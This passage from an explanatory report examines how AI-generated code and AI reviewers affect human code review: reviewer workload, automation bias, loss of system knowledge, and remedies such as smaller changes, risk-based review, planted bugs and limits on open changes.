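The changes may also be longer. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. When the reviewer spent 30 minutes on each change, she would read a little over one line a minute. To keep up now without spending more time in total, she would have to read more than four lines a minute, about 3.6 times as fast. To keep giving each change 30 minutes, she would need 21 hours a week, over half her working time.

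A reviewer in this position can miss a bug even if she doesn't trust the AI at all. She may suspect that the invoice module needs the same correction as the checkout but not have time to look. He et al. cite Parasuraman and Riley's classic human-factors paper, *Humans and Automation* (1997), for the warning that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

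Review has thinned in open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked reviews in public AI projects on GitHub. Since early 2024, someone other than the author has consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per 1,000 changed lines on these pull requests as in early 2024. For pull requests that used AI, the figure was 36% of the early 2024 level. Longer changes explain some of the drop, because the same number of comments on a longer change gives a lower rate per line.

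Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code seem to discuss it rather than simply approve it. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people went back and forth 11.8% more often over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The main problem at the company was that so many changes got no such discussion.

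### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can look in the wrong places because an AI has told her where to look. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the other human-factors work that He and colleagues cite, argues that people should rely on a system only as far as its abilities justify. This is difficult in code review because an AI's comments don't show which bugs it missed.

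In the best experiment on how AI affects human review, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review the programs. The developers did some reviews without help and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers gave them a review that named every planted problem and told them an AI had written it.

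| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review naming every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review they started from | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers listed more problems when they were given ChatGPT's reviews, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's findings and concentrated on the lines it had commented on. The reviews did not help them find more of the planted problems, which two outside developers rated as the most serious.

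So the reviewers added very little to what ChatGPT had found. Without help, they found about half of the planted problems. If they had also found half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of the problems. They contained 50%, so the reviewers found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages and medians, but the loss is larger than in the earlier benchmark example, in which people caught half of what they used to.

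The reviewers in this experiment spent most of an hour on programs of 75 to 528 lines, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. The AI's comments didn't save time, even when they were all correct, because reviewers had to read them and check them against the code. The differences in time could be due to chance, since there were only 24 reviews per condition. A current model would give the reviewer far more than 42% of the problems, which would leave fewer for her to find but also give her less reason to look for them.

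Evidence from daily work is more mixed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,335 pull requests at the appliance maker Beko, 1,568 of them from after the company introduced an AI reviewer.

| | Average time to close, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
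| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Overall, pull requests took longer to close, perhaps because developers had to deal with an average of 3.65 AI comments on each. The exception was Project 2, where closing times halved and people's comments fell by almost four fifths, as would happen if reviewers had started leaving the work to the AI. One Beko developer feared that colleagues would do this, assuming "the bot would have written it" if there were any other problem. But the study had no comparison group, and Project 2 may have had easier changes in the later period.

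Newer experiments mostly test whether people judge code differently when they know that an AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's seniority and whether a label said that the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people spent longer on code with an AI label but didn't scrutinize it differently. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones.

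This is consistent with Tufano and colleagues' findings, since a developer can be suspicious of code that an AI wrote and still rely too much on an AI's review of it. As agents take over both writing and reviewing code, relying too much on AI reviews is the more worrying problem, and the 2024 experiment needs repeating with current models.

### Loss of the knowledge needed to judge

Even with enough time and no AI comments to distract her, a reviewer can fail if she no longer knows the system well enough. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves the operator with the difficult cases but takes away the routine work that would have kept her in practice.

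In the web shop, the developer who once reviewed the invoice module may be the only person who knows that it calculates shipping separately. If agents write and review the next 50 changes to the module, nobody will learn how it works after those changes. A colleague who then has to approve a 51st change from an agent can check whether the code is tidy, but not whether it fits with the rest of the shop.

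Review used to spread some of this knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of the AI agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand it and passed on what they knew. A team that replaces human reviews with AI ones may therefore catch as many bugs but share less of the knowledge it will need later.

There is little evidence that this has already weakened reviewers. He et al. cite a 2026 study that found AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. But measuring the effect on reviewers' judgement would require following the same people for years. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists reviewers' skill development, fatigue and automation bias among the questions that need controlled and field studies.

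Reviewers can rely partly on the author's explanation of a change, but only if the author understands what the agent produced. Practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* paid more attention to the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt when an AI had written the code.

### How much protection review gave before AI

Perhaps little has been lost, because human review often caught little before. At He and colleagues' company, people commented on only 39% of pull requests before the increase. Before Beko introduced its AI reviewer, people there wrote fewer than one comment for every three pull requests. When reviewing without AI, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment missed half of the planted problems.

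Code review was once much more elaborate. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described in 1976. A moderator led each inspection, participants prepared for a meeting, and someone verified the repairs afterwards. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. From the 1990s, teams dropped most of this process to work faster. They may not have lost much by dropping the meetings, because a later study found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone. But the same finding supports careful individual reading, which reviewers now lack time to do.

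Even light review seems to help. Yang and colleagues cite a study of three open-source projects in which greater participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. Review may not be the cause, since well-run projects may have both more reviewers and fewer bugs.

Tests may protect a team better than reading code does, since they run on every change and reviewers get tired. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account of porting Bun, the JavaScript tool he created, is an extreme example of relying on tests. One engineer oversaw the port of 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is about 34 lines a minute around the clock, so one person can't have read them all carefully. Confidence in the result has to come mainly from tests and other automatic checks. The figures are Sumner's own, and speed alone doesn't show that the port was correct.

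A port is also the easiest case for this approach, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The web shop has no older program to compare against, so somebody has to decide whether a €50.00 basket ships free and write that down.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates the problem with planted bugs that break a professional convention. In one, the code calculates part of a year's insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year, when the convention is to use the actual number of days. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. The experiments used only five short functions each, but they show a real limit of AI review. A test can catch such a bug every time, provided that someone who knows the convention has written the test. Tests can therefore replace some of the reading that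 reviewers do, but writing them still takes the specialist knowledge that reviewers risk losing.

### Smaller changes and review by risk

The most obvious remedy is to make each change smaller. Yang and colleagues cite Microsoft research that found larger changes get a smaller share of useful comments, and their own benchmark showed a similar weakness in AI reviewers. One team at the financial data company Bloomberg uses an agent to propose small improvements to its code. According to *Pomona* (2026), the agent opened 39 pull requests in 55 working days, and the team resolved 25 within four hours. The team later raised its limit on the size of a change to 100 lines and added a fixed check that rejects anything longer.

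These are Bloomberg's own figures, and they aren't compared with figures for larger changes. A quick decision also isn't necessarily a careful one. Splitting a change leaves the total amount of code the same. If an agent divides a 600-line change into six requests, the reviewer has to open each one and may no longer notice when one part contradicts another.

Matching human review to the risk of each change reduces the reviewer's work. Suppose 24 of the web shop's 42 weekly changes are low-risk edits, such as documentation corrections. If these need only automatic checks, the reviewer can spend 33 minutes on each of the other 18, slightly more than before the increase. Yang and colleagues recommend matching both human and AI effort to the complexity of the change. In addition, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes don't need human review, and keeping track of the code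 that people no longer read.

Neither team tested its recommendation. The weak point is sorting changes by risk, as with the short settings changes that Cloudflare's rules treat as trivial. Also reading two randomly chosen low-risk changes a week would take the reviewer about an hour and could help the team discover categories it has misjudged.

### Reading before the AI's comments appear

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own comments. She would then search the whole change, and the AI could add what she missed. The suggestion follows directly from their results, but they didn't test it and don't expect it to save time. It also takes some effort to set up. Cloudflare's AI reviewers usually finish within four minutes, before most colleagues open the merge request, so a team would have to hide the AI's comments until the human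 reviewer has finished.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of review problems and remedies, describes a different order of work, in which the code's author runs an AI review and deals with its findings before asking a colleague to review. The colleague then gets a cleaner change. If the team also hides the AI's comments, nothing directs her to particular lines, although she may still assume that the AI has already found everything important. A team can combine the two approaches if the author uses one AI review to tidy up and the colleague sees a second one only after writing her own.

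### Planted bugs and limits on open changes

A team can measure its reviewers' attention by planting bugs, as Tufano and colleagues did. For example, someone at the web shop could open a pull request that changes the shipping rule back to "greater than", with a fixed rule that blocks anyone from merging it. The team should know that these tests happen, but not when.

The results would be imprecise. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted bugs, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A sample of 20 is enough to reveal a team that catches almost nothing, but not to rank individual reviewers or detect a small decline. The experiments show that planted bugs can measure attention in a study, but not that planting them in daily work makes anyone more careful.

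Limiting the number of open changes shortens the wait for review. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of open changes divided by the number the team reviews each week. At 20 reviews a week, a new change waits an average of three weeks when 60 changes are open, but half a week when the limit is 10. Once the limit is reached, agents have to stop opening changes until people catch up. Bloomberg's team had a similar goal of one pull request a day from its agent, but it published no comparison with an unlimited queue.

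The limit would reduce the number of merged pull requests, which is a problem for a company that has promised to double it. The loss to customers may be smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This suggests that writing code faster often doesn't get a product to its users sooner, though it doesn't prove that the additional code was useless, because a release can contain more changes than it used to.

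Engineers could also meet the limit by clearing the queue, approving changes without comment. He and colleagues therefore recommend pairing any output target with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly they review them.
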